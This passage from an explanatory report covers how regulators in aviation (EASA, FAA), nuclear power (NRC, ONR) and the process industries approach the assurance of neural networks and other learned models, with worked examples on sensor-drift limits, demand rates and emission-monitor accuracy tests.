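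These levels are separate from the software levels A to E, which depend on how much harm a failure could do. A Level 1 system can still be dangerous if a pilot follows its bad advice. Luuk van Dijk, Daedalean's co-founder, told Aviation Today that advising pilots carries "actual safety risks", even though it sounds like a modest first step. EASA warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough.

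EASA has developed its guidance in a series of concept papers. The first, in 2021, covered Level 1, and the second, in 2024, added Level 2. EASA describes the second paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and warns that following it doesn't guarantee approval. EASA can still apply the objectives to a particular project by citing them in a certification review item, a document that records how an applicant will deal with an unusual feature.

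Several objectives follow the W directly. Developers must quantify how much worse the network could perform in service than in testing, and show that converting it for the aircraft's hardware doesn't degrade it. Other objectives require that pilots get enough explanation to use the output sensibly, and that the system record data for accident investigators. Some objectives are hard to meet, especially the limit on errors in service. EASA's two-year MLEAP project looked for practical ways to meet the objectives, which EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* calls "concrete means of compliance".

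At first, EASA will consider only networks that learn from labelled examples before installation, and none in Level A or B software or hardware, according to *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a comparison of the European and American approaches by engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace. EASA also won't lower a network's level just because the network is part of a larger system. That probably rules out, for now, the suggestion by Dmitriev and colleagues that several dissimilar Level D networks could together do a Level C job.

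The proposed third concept paper came out in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards) and symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and knowledge). EASA (2026) says this is the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap.

### The draft rule

EASA's concept papers are not binding, so the agency has begun to turn them into rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07 (November 2025), responds to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. In aviation, these requirements take effect through EASA's own rules. EASA proposes detailed specifications for this purpose and hopes to extend them later to areas of aviation that the act doesn't cover.

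Ryan reports that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work alongside them. These correspond to Levels 1 and 2. EASA left Level 3, reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, and large language models were still a research topic at its AI conference in September 2026. mefby's *easa ai concept paper*, a personal essay, quotes EASA as saying that artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". That refers to a hypothetical system able to do anything, so it doesn't rule out a language model for one narrow job, but EASA has no finished guidance for that either.

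The proposal alone would not give a manufacturer a route to approval, because it contains only the general framework. A second proposal is needed to write that framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), but had not issued it by September. EASA normally publishes comments together with its replies, and its replies on the first proposal were still outstanding then, so there is no full public record of the objections. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* schedules this whole phase of rulemaking for 2024 to 2027.

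### The FAA begins with single projects

The FAA started a few years later and has issued no comparable rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance consists mainly of seven principles, which *Finding Common Ground* summarises. Applicants should use existing safety processes unless these clearly don't work, and they must show that an AI system is safe before anyone adopts it. They should introduce AI in small steps and gain experience first in lower-risk settings, such as drones and cargo flights. The FAA prefers standards that the industry writes by consensus. It warns against treating AI as a person, because the designers remain responsible for what it does. It distinguishes fixed systems ("learned" AI) from adaptive ones ("learning" AI) and will approve only fixed ones at first.

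The FAA uses issue papers for anything that existing methods don't cover. Each records how a particular applicant will show that an unusual design meets the rules. Collins Aerospace used this process for a small network that recommends an efficient cruising altitude. Conventional software can make the same recommendation but needs much more computation. Collins gave the FAA test results and a description of the network, its operational design domain, its data and its training. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can show that the network meets the rules.

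Collins deliberately chose an easy case. The network only advises the pilot, so it is Level D. Kyle Ford of Collins says in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) that the function wasn't new and that the goal was to test the route to certification. He says this took over a year of work with the FAA and concludes that they "proved it could be done".

This is the most advanced agreement in the United States, but it does not address the hardest problems. Level D did not require anyone to trace the network's weights to anything. The network also replaces an existing algorithm, so engineers can calculate the right answer for any input, as they can for a fuel gauge. With a Level C network that processes camera images, engineers would have to trace the weights and could not calculate the right answer for every input.

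### A standard that keeps slipping

Both authorities hope to rely on a common standard, as they do with DO-178. Since 2019, the joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing one, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It puts the W-shaped process between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware, which stay as they are.

According to EUROCAE, the committee's secretary is Radoslaw Zakrzewski, who made the case for certifying fuel-gauge networks in his 1999 patent and still works for Simmonds Precision. The document editor is David Redman, who worked on the 2020 industry study of machine learning.

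The first edition of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed, and only in functions that the safety assessment puts at Level C or below. It won't cover security or human factors. A second edition is due to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

In 2021, Balduzzi and colleagues expected the standard by the end of 2022. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The target date has since moved from June to the end of December 2026. The companion document of worked examples, once planned for the second quarter of 2026, is now planned for June 2027.

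EASA's main concern is the delay, because it wants the standard in time for its own rulemaking. The committee probably can't go much faster, because it needs agreement among companies and regulators that have very little experience certifying neural networks.

### Process or behaviour

The FAA has a different objection. It thinks the draft standard puts too much emphasis on how developers build a network and not enough on evaluating the network they install.

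DO-178 is open to the same criticism, but the criticism matters more for neural networks. Rushby's defence of DO-178 is that extra work makes a perfect program more likely. That doesn't help with a network that reads camera images, because an assessor needs to know how often the network makes errors and how large they are, and can't learn either from a record of careful work.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed what it wants applicants to write requirements about and then demonstrate on the finished system, as *Finding Common Ground* reports:

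- how closely the output agrees with the expected output;
- how the network behaves both inside and outside its operational design domain;
- the error to expect in use;
- the statistical confidence in the output;
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly;
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

For the landing system, such requirements might limit the average error in distance, the share of images on which the error exceeds 50 metres, and how far the estimate may shift when the image gets a little darker.

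The objection is only partly fair, because learning assurance includes tests of the converted network on the aircraft's hardware. A regulator also needs some evidence about the process to interpret any test result. In the example of the 100 networks, the same network scores 3.4% on one set of images and 5% on another. Only the development records show that the team used the first set to choose the network, and an inspector can't discover that from the installed weights. A regulator could avoid this problem by keeping its own secret test images, but it would have to collect them across the whole operational design domain. The FAA's own list also includes the completeness of the data, which concerns the process.

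The objection is stronger for failure rates. A major failure condition must be a hundred times rarer than the limit for a minor one, and the standard will set more objectives for a Level C network than for a Level D one. But nobody has shown that meeting the extra objectives makes a network fail a hundred times less often.

In principle, testing could supply the missing evidence at these levels. A developer with a fleet of test aircraft or a trustworthy simulator might complete the 300,000 failure-free hours needed for a major failure condition, but is very unlikely to complete the 30 million needed for a hazardous one. The cap at Level C therefore roughly matches what testing can show, though SAE International and EUROCAE justify it by the novelty of the technology. If the committee later raises the cap, developers will need an argument based on something else, such as a proof or a trusted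 monitor.

### The first approvals

No known public record shows that EASA or the FAA had approved a neural network for use on board a civil aircraft by December 2026. Several forecast dates for a first approval have passed. *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* (Warwick) reported that Daedalean expected approval by early 2025 for a camera system that warns pilots of small aircraft about other traffic. *Inside Daedalean’s push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the company's chief executive was aiming for the end of that year. *Finding Common Ground* also gives the end of 2025 as the date for EASA's first formal approvals. Daedalean's own timeline lists an FAA issue paper and an EASA certification review item as done, and a certified product as the next step.

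In July 2026, EASA approved a system for Embraer's E2 airliners that warns pilots when they are about to run off the end of a runway, but this is not evidence that the agency has accepted a neural network. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, suggested that EASA's first AI approval might be for a system of this kind. However, Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) doesn't mention machine learning. It describes algorithms that use speed, weight, flap setting, braking capacity and runway condition to calculate whether enough runway is left, which conventional software can do.

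The Collins altitude adviser is the closest known case in the United States. The FAA has agreed on how Collins can show compliance, but only at Level D, and it has not yet approved the product.

An approval would also apply to only one set of weights. Daedalean plans to load improved versions of its network into aircraft from time to time, and each will differ from the one the authority examined. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, told the panel described by Evans that he hopes updates will be possible without full recertification. He added that regulators and industry have yet to define how this would work.

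## Nuclear power: checking instruments with learned models

The learned models that have come closest to a reactor's safety systems check its sensors but don't control anything, which makes them easier to assure than a landing system. A wrong estimate can cause a needless calibration or leave a drifting sensor in service for longer, but it can't move a control rod. Engineers can also treat the model's error like that of any other measuring device and subtract it from the plant's existing error budget.

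### From diagnosis to signal checking

Uhrig's *Use of Neural Networks in the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* describes nine projects at the University of Tennessee around 1990. In one, a network learned to recognise seven kinds of accident, such as a broken steam line, from 27 readings on a training simulator. It identified each accident within two minutes, and two of them before the simulated plant shut down. In another, a network modelled the efficiency of a reactor from about 60 weekly sets of measurements. Its estimates were usually within 0.1% of the measured values on its training data, and within 0.5% on a nearly identical reactor next door.

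Uhrig acknowledges that much of this was still feasibility work. The accident network could only choose among seven known kinds of accident, so it could not correctly identify an eighth. Researchers also had not agreed how to build or train a network, even for a given set of data. In *Neural Network Benchmark for SMORN-VII*, Ciftcioglu and Türkcan (1996) tried to establish some common rules by giving research groups the same measurements from a working plant, and they analysed nine reports.

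Accident diagnosis advanced slowly, and in 2022 the NRC's *Exploring Advanced Computational Tools and Techniques with Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* still listed it among potential applications. Signal checking, however, did reach plants. The Halden Reactor Project in Norway built the PEANO system between 1995 and 2000 and tested it in Europe, according to *On-Line Monitoring of Instrument Channel Performance in Nuclear Power Plant Using PEANO*. In the United States, Argonne National Laboratory developed the Multivariate State Estimation Technique (MSET), which three power reactors were using by early 2000 (Olshan, 2000, *Summary of Meeting to Discuss the Staff's Review of EPRI Topical Report*).

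MSET stores a selection of past plant states, each a full set of sensor readings. It compares the current readings with these states and uses a weighted mix of them to estimate what the sensors should show. It isn't a neural network, but its behaviour also comes from data. In 1996 the US Department of Energy funded a contest between MSET and two neural-network systems on data from a Florida reactor, but the money ran out before any formal testing. NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, which University of Tennessee researchers wrote for the agency, still judged MSET clearly the most advanced of the three.

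### A request for eight years between calibrations

A reactor's safety system has several sensors for each important quantity, such as the pressure of the cooling water. Sensors drift, so US plants had to calibrate every one at each refuelling outage, typically every 18 months to two years. To do this, technicians feed the sensor a known signal and compare its reading with the correct value. Fewer than 5% of the 50 to 150 instruments calibrated needed any correction, and each calibration cost between $900 and $2,000. A plant with 100 such instruments would spend at least $90,000 per outage to find fewer than five that needed correcting. The work also exposes people to radiation and can damage a healthy sensor.

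In 1998 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US electricity industry's research body, asked the NRC to approve an alternative to calibrating instruments on a fixed schedule. According to EPRI, its topical report TR-104965 proposes on-line monitoring instead. While the plant is running, a computer estimates the true value of each quantity from other sensors, and engineers check how far each reading is from the estimate. A small difference is acceptable. If the difference is larger, the instrument is calibrated at the next outage, and if it exceeds a final limit, the plant must declare the instrument inoperable.

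The NRC's staff had four objections. A running reactor stays near one operating point, so monitoring doesn't check a sensor over its whole range, and in particular doesn't check it at the trip setpoint, the reading that triggers a shutdown. The estimate is less accurate than the reference signal in a calibration. Nobody can trace its accuracy to a national standard. Finally, technicians would look at the instruments less often, so they might miss other signs of trouble. The staff initially concluded that monitoring might not adequately show that an instrument worked, which would make the plant less safe.

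EPRI replied that the NRC should judge the method as a whole instead of comparing it with calibration one function at a time. It argued that the estimate was slightly less accurate but good enough to reveal drift, and that plants would check for drift far more often. Plants would also calibrate at least one sensor in each group at every outage, using a method traceable to national standards. They would rotate through the sensors, so a group of four would all be calibrated after four fuel cycles. With two-year cycles, this would take eight years, the maximum EPRI proposed. The V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, which had used a monitoring program for eight years, told the NRC that the benefits far outweighed an insignificant loss of safety.

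### Fourteen conditions

The NRC issued its evaluation on 24 July 2000. It accepted the general concept of on-line monitoring and agreed that, taken as a whole, monitoring gives more assurance than one calibration per outage that instruments work throughout the cycle. But a plant that wanted to calibrate less often had to apply for a change to its own licence and meet 14 requirements. The most important were these:

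- The plant must put a firm bound on the uncertainty of the estimate and allow for it in the acceptance limits or the setpoint calculation.
- The method must distinguish a drifting sensor from a real change in the plant, or the plant must have procedures that make up for this.
- The plant must leave out sensors that always operate near one end of their range, unless it can justify including them.
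- The limits must give high confidence, which the NRC put at "95%/95%", that a sensor's drift stays within the amount assumed in the setpoint calculation.
- The monitoring equipment must be isolated from the safety instruments.
- Nuclear quality-assurance rules apply to the algorithm and its software, and the plant must test both with simulated signals of known accuracy before each scheduled use.

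The NRC did not review or endorse either of the two algorithms in EPRI's report. One was MSET, and the other was the Instrumentation and Calibration Monitoring Program (ICMP), a refined form of averaging that the V.C. Summer plant was using. The NRC left the choice to each plant. Olshan writes that EPRI had narrowed its request at a meeting in February 2000, when it asked the NRC to approve the concept without the proposed changes to the operating limits in plants' licences.

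This was a sensible way to divide the problem, and nobody had to explain a stored state or a weight. But it postponed the hardest part, which was determining how wrong the estimate can be. Every condition about limits depends on that error, and according to the NRC review, it is much more complicated to determine than EPRI's report had suggested.

### Subtracting the estimate's uncertainty

Engineers place a trip setpoint some distance inside the limit that the safety analysis assumes. That distance allows for everything that can make the instrument wrong, including drift. Monitoring has to catch a sensor before it drifts further than the allowance, and the estimate's own error uses up part of the room. When the sources of error are independent, the largest acceptable difference between reading and estimate is

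$$L = \sqrt{D^2 + T^2 + C^2 - U^2 - P^2}$$

$D$ is the allowance for drift, $T$ the accuracy of the test equipment and $C$ the accuracy of the calibration. All three come from the plant's existing setpoint calculation. $U$ is the largest expected uncertainty of the estimate, and $P$ is a penalty for monitoring the sensor at only one operating point. If the setpoint calculation treats $D$, $T$ and $C$ as dependent, $(D+T+C)^2$ replaces the sum of their squares.

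The terms are squared because independent random errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The difference engineers observe, combined with the two errors monitoring adds, must not exceed the original allowance, so $L^2 + U^2 + P^2$ can be at most $D^2 + T^2 + C^2$.

Suppose a pressure sensor may drift by 1.2% of its range over an 18-month cycle, and engineers check the data every three months. The sensor could go on drifting for three months after a check, so only 15/18 of the allowance is available, and $D$ is 1.0%. Let $T$ and $C$ be 0.5% each and $P$ 0.25%. With an estimate good to 0.5%,

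$$L = \sqrt{1.0 + 0.25 + 0.25 - 0.25 - 0.0625} \approx 1.09\%$$

If the estimate is accurate only to within 1.0%, the limit falls to 0.66%. At 1.2%, the number under the square root is negative, and the method is useless for this sensor because the estimate's uncertainty alone exceeds the total allowed error.

The regulator therefore doesn't have to set a minimum accuracy for the model. A plant with a poor model has to calibrate its sensors more often. In an example in the NRC review, a less certain estimate brings a slowly drifting sensor's calibration forward by almost a year. This works only if the plant doesn't underestimate $U$, which would give it a wider limit than it should have.

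### Networks that reproduce their own inputs

The usual neural network for this job is autoassociative, meaning engineers train it to output the same readings it receives. One of its three hidden layers is a bottleneck with fewer neurons than there are sensors, which prevents the network from simply copying each input across. A network for 20 sensors might have to compress their readings into four numbers and rebuild all 20 from those, which it can do only by learning how the readings normally relate to each other. When one sensor drifts, its reading no longer fits the others, and the network should output roughly what that sensor ought to show.

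Engineers can estimate $U$ for such a network with a formula that gives an interval around each output, or with Monte Carlo methods, which repeat the estimate many times on randomly varied data. The formula for $L$ then applies as it does for any other method. Training begins from random weights, so two networks trained on the same data can agree closely on those data but differ on new readings. Like MSET's, a network's estimates are unreliable outside the range of its training data, so developers add a module that warns when the plant has moved into unfamiliar conditions. The training data must also be free of errors, because a network trained on readings from a sensor that had already drifted will treat the drift as normal.

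Spillover is a subtler problem. The network's estimate for a sensor depends partly on that sensor's own reading, so when the sensor drifts, the estimate drifts with it. Suppose the estimate moves by 40% of the drift. The visible difference is then only 60% of the drift, and in the example above it reaches the 1.09% limit when the sensor is already 1.8% off, which exceeds the original allowance of 1.22% before any subtraction for monitoring. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that the estimate's error is independent of the drift. Engineers have to measure the effect by disturbing one input at a time, and tighten the limit accordingly.

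Networks also took a lot of work to build. The Halden researchers compared an autoassociative network with a statistical method that first combines the readings into a few uncorrelated signals, then passes each through a tiny network with two hidden neurons. The two performed about equally well, but the autoassociative network took three days to build and the statistical method took half a day, so PEANO switched to the statistical method. A large network's main advantage is that it can represent strongly nonlinear relationships, and the relationships between a plant's sensors had turned out to be mostly linear.

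### Averaging wins the approvals

ICMP, the averaging program at V.C. Summer, does without any model of the plant. For each sensor it counts how many others in the group agree with it within a tolerance. If $m_i$ is a sensor's reading and $C_i$ this count, the estimate is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sum C_i\,m_i}{\sum C_i}$$

when all sensors are considered equally reliable. Three sensors that read 100.0, 100.2 and 103.0, with a tolerance of 0.5, get counts of 1, 1 and 0. The estimate is 100.1, and the third sensor stands out by 2.9. A plain average would be 101.1, and the third sensor would stand out by only 1.9.

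Plain averaging also has spillover, but engineers know its size in advance. In a group of four, one sensor's drift moves the average by a quarter of that drift, whatever the plant is doing. Averaging also needs no training, so nobody has to check whether the plant still behaves as it did in the training data. The NRC review predicted in 2006 that regulators might favour averaging for this simplicity, and the record since then supports the prediction.

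In France, the state utility EdF had already introduced a method very similar to ICMP at all 54 of its nuclear units, with its regulator's approval. In Britain, the Sizewell B plant chose averaging by Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), an American company. EPRI reports that the plant's owner hoped to extend the programme to nearly 2,500 sensors.

Learned models did less well. EPRI published a guide to the licence application, *On-Line Monitoring* (2002), and tried MSET-based software at six plants. In 2004 an intellectual property dispute forced the supplier to replace MSET with another algorithm. V.C. Summer, one of the six plants, later applied for a licence change (NRC, *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station License Amendment Request*, 2006), but no known public record shows that the NRC granted it. The Palo Verde plant in Arizona used a different MSET-based product, which detected a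 failed temperature sensor and a failing pump seal. By 2005 its owner still hadn't decided whether longer calibration intervals would justify the cost of an application.

AMS tried again in July 2020 with a method for pressure, level and flow sensors that uses a plain average. *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* shows that NRC staff worried most about common-mode drift, in which every sensor in a group drifts the same way. The average then drifts with them, so no sensor stands out. This is rare, but it happened at the Millstone plant in Connecticut in 1987, when oil leaked slowly from a whole group of pressure sensors. AMS had found no such case in its data, but it added a requirement that the plant must calibrate at least one sensor in each group within a set time, however good the data look.

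The strongest evidence came from Sizewell B, which had been running monitoring and manual calibration side by side. The two agreed in 81.8% of cases. In 17.7%, monitoring flagged a sensor that was fine, which leads only to an unnecessary check. In the other 0.5%, manual calibration found a fault that monitoring had missed. That 0.5% is a share of all cases, and most sensors hadn't drifted, so it understates how often monitoring missed the ones that had. If 5% had drifted, monitoring missed one in ten of them. AMS argued that human error in manual calibration would have caused more problems than these missed faults, and the NRC staff found the overall evidence adequate.

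Much of the argument compared drift monitoring with existing practice in this way. Drift monitoring can detect 31 of the 35 ways in which the sensors can fail, and the staff pointed out that ordinary calibration doesn't test for the other four either. Because calibration was an established procedure with a known record, the new method had a clear and modest standard to beat.

The NRC approved the method in August 2021, according to AMS. In September 2022, NRC staff discussed a planned application with the operator of the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The agency later approved the application for Units 1 and 2, the first use of the method under the 2021 approval.

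Averaging has been easier to get approved than learned models because its errors are easier to bound, not because it detects faults better. It can't detect a whole group of sensors drifting together, so a backstop calibration covers that failure. A learned model that includes other kinds of sensor can detect this drift, because the temperatures and flows no longer match the pressures. It can also check quantities that have only two sensors, where averaging can't show which one is wrong.

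### Cameras in the plant

Newer proposals concern images, where no simple average is available. *Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning* (Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues, 2021) examines two jobs that take many staff hours: reading the dials of a plant's several thousand analogue instruments, and watching for fires. It assumes the worst case, in which the camera system replaces equipment important to safety, and compares that system with the requirements for digital instruments and controls.

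Their most telling point is that vision networks from two suppliers may not be independent. Nuclear designers guard against common faults by using two systems of different design. But developers of vision networks often train on the same public collections of images, and it isn't always possible to find out how much two collections overlap. The two networks may therefore share blind spots that nobody can trace. Overlap can also spoil testing if some of the test images were in the training data. A plant could deal with the testing problem by photographing its own dials, but shared blind spots are harder to deal with because the plant can't inspect its suppliers' training data.

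The report is research for the US Department of Energy, and it warns against using it as a guideline.

### What the regulators say now

In 2024 the NRC, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. The principles are not binding and do not approve any system. The regulators advise developers to start from established safety engineering and to consider both how much harm a failure could do and how autonomously the system operates. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* cites the principles as part of the basis for its approach.

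ONR has since tried out its approach on examples. In a seven-month "sandbox", regulators and companies worked through how to assure AI for computer vision and for classifying data, before anyone asked for permission to use it. In findings published in May (ONR, 2026), the regulators concluded that there was "limited established relevant good practice" to serve as a benchmark (quoted in World Nuclear News, *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*). Operators can still propose using AI, but without a benchmark each must build its safety case from scratch. A route map that the safety consultancy Adelard helped prepare for ONR proposes research on system architecture, data and standards, and on building up expertise at ONR and in industry.

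The NRC is at a similar stage. Its *FY26 AI Strategic Plan*, from September 2025, covers the agency's own use of AI. That same month, an NRC working group was considering nine options for guidance on AI in the plants the agency regulates, and judged four of them least suitable given how AI was being used and how mature it was. The group was also weighing six recommendations from outside researchers, including a pilot programme to evaluate AI that the industry is likely to use. The agency's seventh AI workshop, which NRC (2026) announced on 3 September, took place on 15 September and covered the NRC's internal uses of AI and progress on regulatory and technical questions.

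No known public record shows that, by December 2026, either regulator had approved a learned model to control a reactor or decide when to shut one down. The argument that worked for sensor monitoring would be of limited help for these uses. A controller has no unused drift allowance from which to subtract its errors, and its mistakes could affect the plant long before the next calibration. Some of the NRC's existing guides also assume human operators. Nuclear Engineering International lists gaps in the guides on manual tests and inspections, safety-related software, and keeping control rooms fit for people to work in. If AI ran the plant without operators, the control room rules might have to focus on protecting the equipment instead.

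## Process industries: learned controllers outside the safety system

Refineries and chemical plants have gone further than nuclear plants and let learned models move valves. They began in the 1990s. Nobody had to certify the models first, because designers already assume that a plant's ordinary controller will sometimes fail, and the safety claim depends on a separate shutdown system, relief valves and other layers of protection.

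### Why chemical plants could start early

Some important quantities in a refinery, such as the boiling range of a fuel, can take a laboratory hours to measure. A neural network can estimate them every minute from temperatures, pressures and flows that the plant already records, and the next laboratory sample shows whether the estimate was right. A bad estimate usually leads to some off-specification product and nothing worse. Engineers also use networks to model the plant, so that a controller can predict the effect of moving a valve before it does so. *Review of the applications of neural networks in chemical process control* (Hussain, 1999) reports that engineers had already used networks extensively to analyse sensor data, detect faults and model nonlinear processes, but that their use for control was more recent.

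IEC 61508 sets conditions for leaving a controller outside the safety system. Designers must identify the controller's foreseeable dangerous failures, keep the safety system separate from it, and base any failure rate they claim on experience or analysis. They may not claim a rate below one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or roughly 0.1 a year. They need the controller to be no worse than that, but they gain nothing by proving it is better, so they rarely have to argue about what is inside it.

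Aircraft designers can't easily copy this arrangement, because a Simplex back-up has to go on flying, whereas most chemical processes can simply stop.

### Ten times as many demands

Suppose that a controller lets the pressure in a vessel climb too high 0.1 times a year, that the shutdown function fails one time in 100, and that the relief valve also fails one time in 100. The vessel then ruptures at a rate of

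$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 10^{-5}\ \text{per year}$$

or once in 100,000 years. Now the company installs a learned controller that causes ten times as many demands, one a year. Nothing has changed in the shutdown system or the valve, but the rupture rate is now $10^{-4}$ per year, or once in 10,000 years.

If the company tolerates only the original rate, the shutdown function must now fail no more than one time in 1,000, which raises the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3. That can require extra hardware, which the savings from a better controller would have to pay for. In tables from Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a programmable device can be used alone at SIL 2 if 90 to 99% of its failures are safe or detected, but at SIL 3 it needs a second device that can take over.

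Multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand gives too high a figure when demands are frequent. Suppose a shutdown function breaks 0.02 times a year and technicians test it once a year, so that it is out of action about 1% of the time. With a demand every month, multiplying gives $12 \times 0.01 = 0.12$ unprotected demands a year. But the first demand after each break reveals the fault, so there can't be more unprotected demands than breaks, or 0.02 a year. For this reason IEC 61508 grades a function by its failures per hour instead of per demand once demands come more than once a year. The learned controller in the example is right at that boundary, with one demand a year.

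A learned controller can also undermine the independence of the layers of protection. Engineers size a relief valve for particular upsets, and its one in 100 chance of failing when needed applies only to those upsets. A conventional control loop usually moves one valve. A learned controller may move several together and produce a flow that the engineers didn't consider when they sized the relief valve. Designers can assume that the controller might send any combination of commands, and check that the protection copes with the worst one. They then don't need to understand the network, but they may have to restrict how far it can move each valve.

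The failure rate is harder to establish. To show at 95% confidence that a controller causes no more than 0.1 demands a year, a plant would need 30 years of operation without a single demand. Engineers can instead start with a cautious assumed rate and count the demands that occur. Lundteigen's list of what a safety specification must contain, taken from IEC 61511, includes the assumed sources and rate of demand. If the learned controller in the example causes one demand a year, operators will probably notice within a few years, and the shutdown system will very likely work each time. This is an advantage over a system whose failures become visible only as accidents.

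### What two British studies found in 2001

Britain's Health and Safety Executive commissioned a review of neural networks in safety-related work from Paulo Lisboa of Liverpool John Moores University. In *Industrial Use of Safety-Related Artificial Neural Networks* (2001), Lisboa found that companies were already selling neural networks for such work and that some were in routine use, including for cancer screening and fire detection in office blocks. US regulators had approved some as medical devices. In the process industries, Lisboa saw the most promise in using them to monitor plants more closely, so that operators could plan maintenance better and keep equipment in service longer.

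Lisboa concluded that networks succeed commercially when they fit into routine practice, but that much of the development work still focused on performance in idealised conditions. Lisboa therefore wanted developers to check a network's responses against established knowledge of the field as well as test its performance. This check is easier in a chemical plant than in many other places because an engineer usually knows, for example, that more steam should make a column hotter.

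In *Establishing safety criteria for artificial neural networks*, Kurd and Kelly draw a more pessimistic lesson from the same field. Citing the review, they say that networks in safety-critical systems had been restricted to advisory roles because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument. This describes most industrial uses well enough, but a fire detector that sounds an alarm by itself does more than advise.

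The other study was a two-year programme at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne with the computer services company EDS and 24 international companies based in Britain. *Industrial application of neural networks*, by Lennox, Montague and colleagues, describes the programme's main activities, which included monitoring a vitrification process (which turns material into glass) for faults and controlling a petrol engine with a predictive model.

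*Industrial process control using neural networks* (Sorin, Broussard and Roblin, 2001) describes the need to verify stability as one of the problems with neural network control, though many other adaptive control loops have the same problem. *Automated product grade transitions, exposing the inherent and latent dangers* (Turner, 2007) covers a specific case from manufacturing, in which a controller automatically moves a plant from one grade of product to another.

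Grade changes are risky for a network because a plant spends most of its time making one grade or the other and collects little data on the conditions in between. A network can fit both grades well and still have a slope with the wrong sign between them. A controller that uses such a model will open a valve that it should close, and the resulting error may make it open the valve further. Ordinary accuracy tests would miss this if the test data had the same gap. Turner's references include Zakrzewski's 2001 paper on bounding a network's error. A similar calculation could bound the network's slope, which would let an engineer check that the slope never changes sign.

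### Emission monitors that nobody opens up

US environmental rules require operators of many boilers and gas turbines to monitor nitrogen oxide emissions continuously, usually with a gas analyser in the stack. A predictive emission monitoring system replaces the analyser with a model, often a neural network, that estimates emissions from fuel flow, temperatures and similar readings. In Performance Specification 16, issued in 2009, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out how an operator can get such a system accepted.

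The EPA's main requirement is a comparison with a reference instrument. If the operator wants to use the model to show that the plant complies with its emission limit, testers make at least nine comparisons at each of three operating levels: low, medium and high. For each level they calculate the relative accuracy

$$RA = \frac{|\bar d| + t\,s/\sqrt{n}}{\bar R}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference between instrument and model, $s$ the standard deviation of the differences, $n$ the number of comparisons and $\bar R$ the average reference reading. The factor $t$, which is 2.306 for nine comparisons, allows for the small sample.

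Suppose that the reference readings average 80 parts per million, the average difference is 4 and the standard deviation is 6. The allowance for the small sample is $2.306 \times 6/3 = 4.6$, and

$$RA = \frac{4 + 4.6}{80} \approx 10.8\%$$

The limit is 20% for readings between 10 and 100 parts per million, so the model passes. Above 100 parts per million the limit is 10%, and the same percentage would fail. If the model reads low by more than the allowance of 4.6, the operator must scale its output up. The model must also pass tests of its scatter and of how well it follows changes in the reference readings.

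The checks continue after approval. The system must look for failed sensors at least once a day, because the model can keep producing plausible numbers when an input has failed. The operator compares the model with a portable analyser or the reference method every quarter in the first year, and runs a full set of nine comparisons each year.

As with the NRC's conditions for sensor monitoring, the regulator doesn't have to understand the model if it can keep checking the output. Measured by routine regulatory use, this is probably the most successful assurance argument for a learned model in any of these industries. But it depends on features of the job that a safety function lacks. An independent instrument can measure the right answer, a moderate error does harm only slowly, and the regulator mostly cares about averages. The yearly test takes a few hours in conditions the operator has chosen,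 so it shows very little about what the model would do in a rare upset, which is the only time a shutdown function is needed.

### A distillation column in Japan

On 17 January 2022, Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, and the chemical company JSR began using a learned controller to run a distillation column. It ran the column for 35 days. JSR later sold that part of its business to the oil company ENEOS, and the new owner, ENEOS Materials, kept using the controller.

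The controller learned by trial and error on a simulator, using reinforcement learning. Engineers then checked it against records of past operation before connecting it to the plant. Until then, operators had adjusted the valves by hand, because conventional controllers couldn't keep the column's product at the right quality and its liquid level steady while using as much of the varying supply of waste heat as possible.

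In March 2023 the two companies announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller after about a year of use. They reported that it cut steam consumption and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual operation. The same trained model kept working through summer and winter and after a maintenance shutdown. ENEOS has since used learned systems, developed with the AI company Preferred Networks, on units at its Kawasaki refinery.

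These are good results, and they come from a working plant. But the controller was compared with operators turning valves by hand, so the results don't show that it would beat good automatic control on a column where that was possible. The record is also too short to be strong evidence of safety. Even if the controller caused no demands on the shutdown system in those 35 days, that would show with 95% confidence only that it causes fewer than 31 a year. A year without any demands would lower that limit to three, which is still thirty times the usual assumption of 0.1 a year. There is no known public count of the demands so far.

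The learned controller took over a job that people had been doing outside the safety system, so the companies could start without that evidence. They needed reason to think that the controller would not cause many more demands on the safety system than the operators had, and that the existing protection could handle the extra demands if it did.

### What IEC 61508 says about AI

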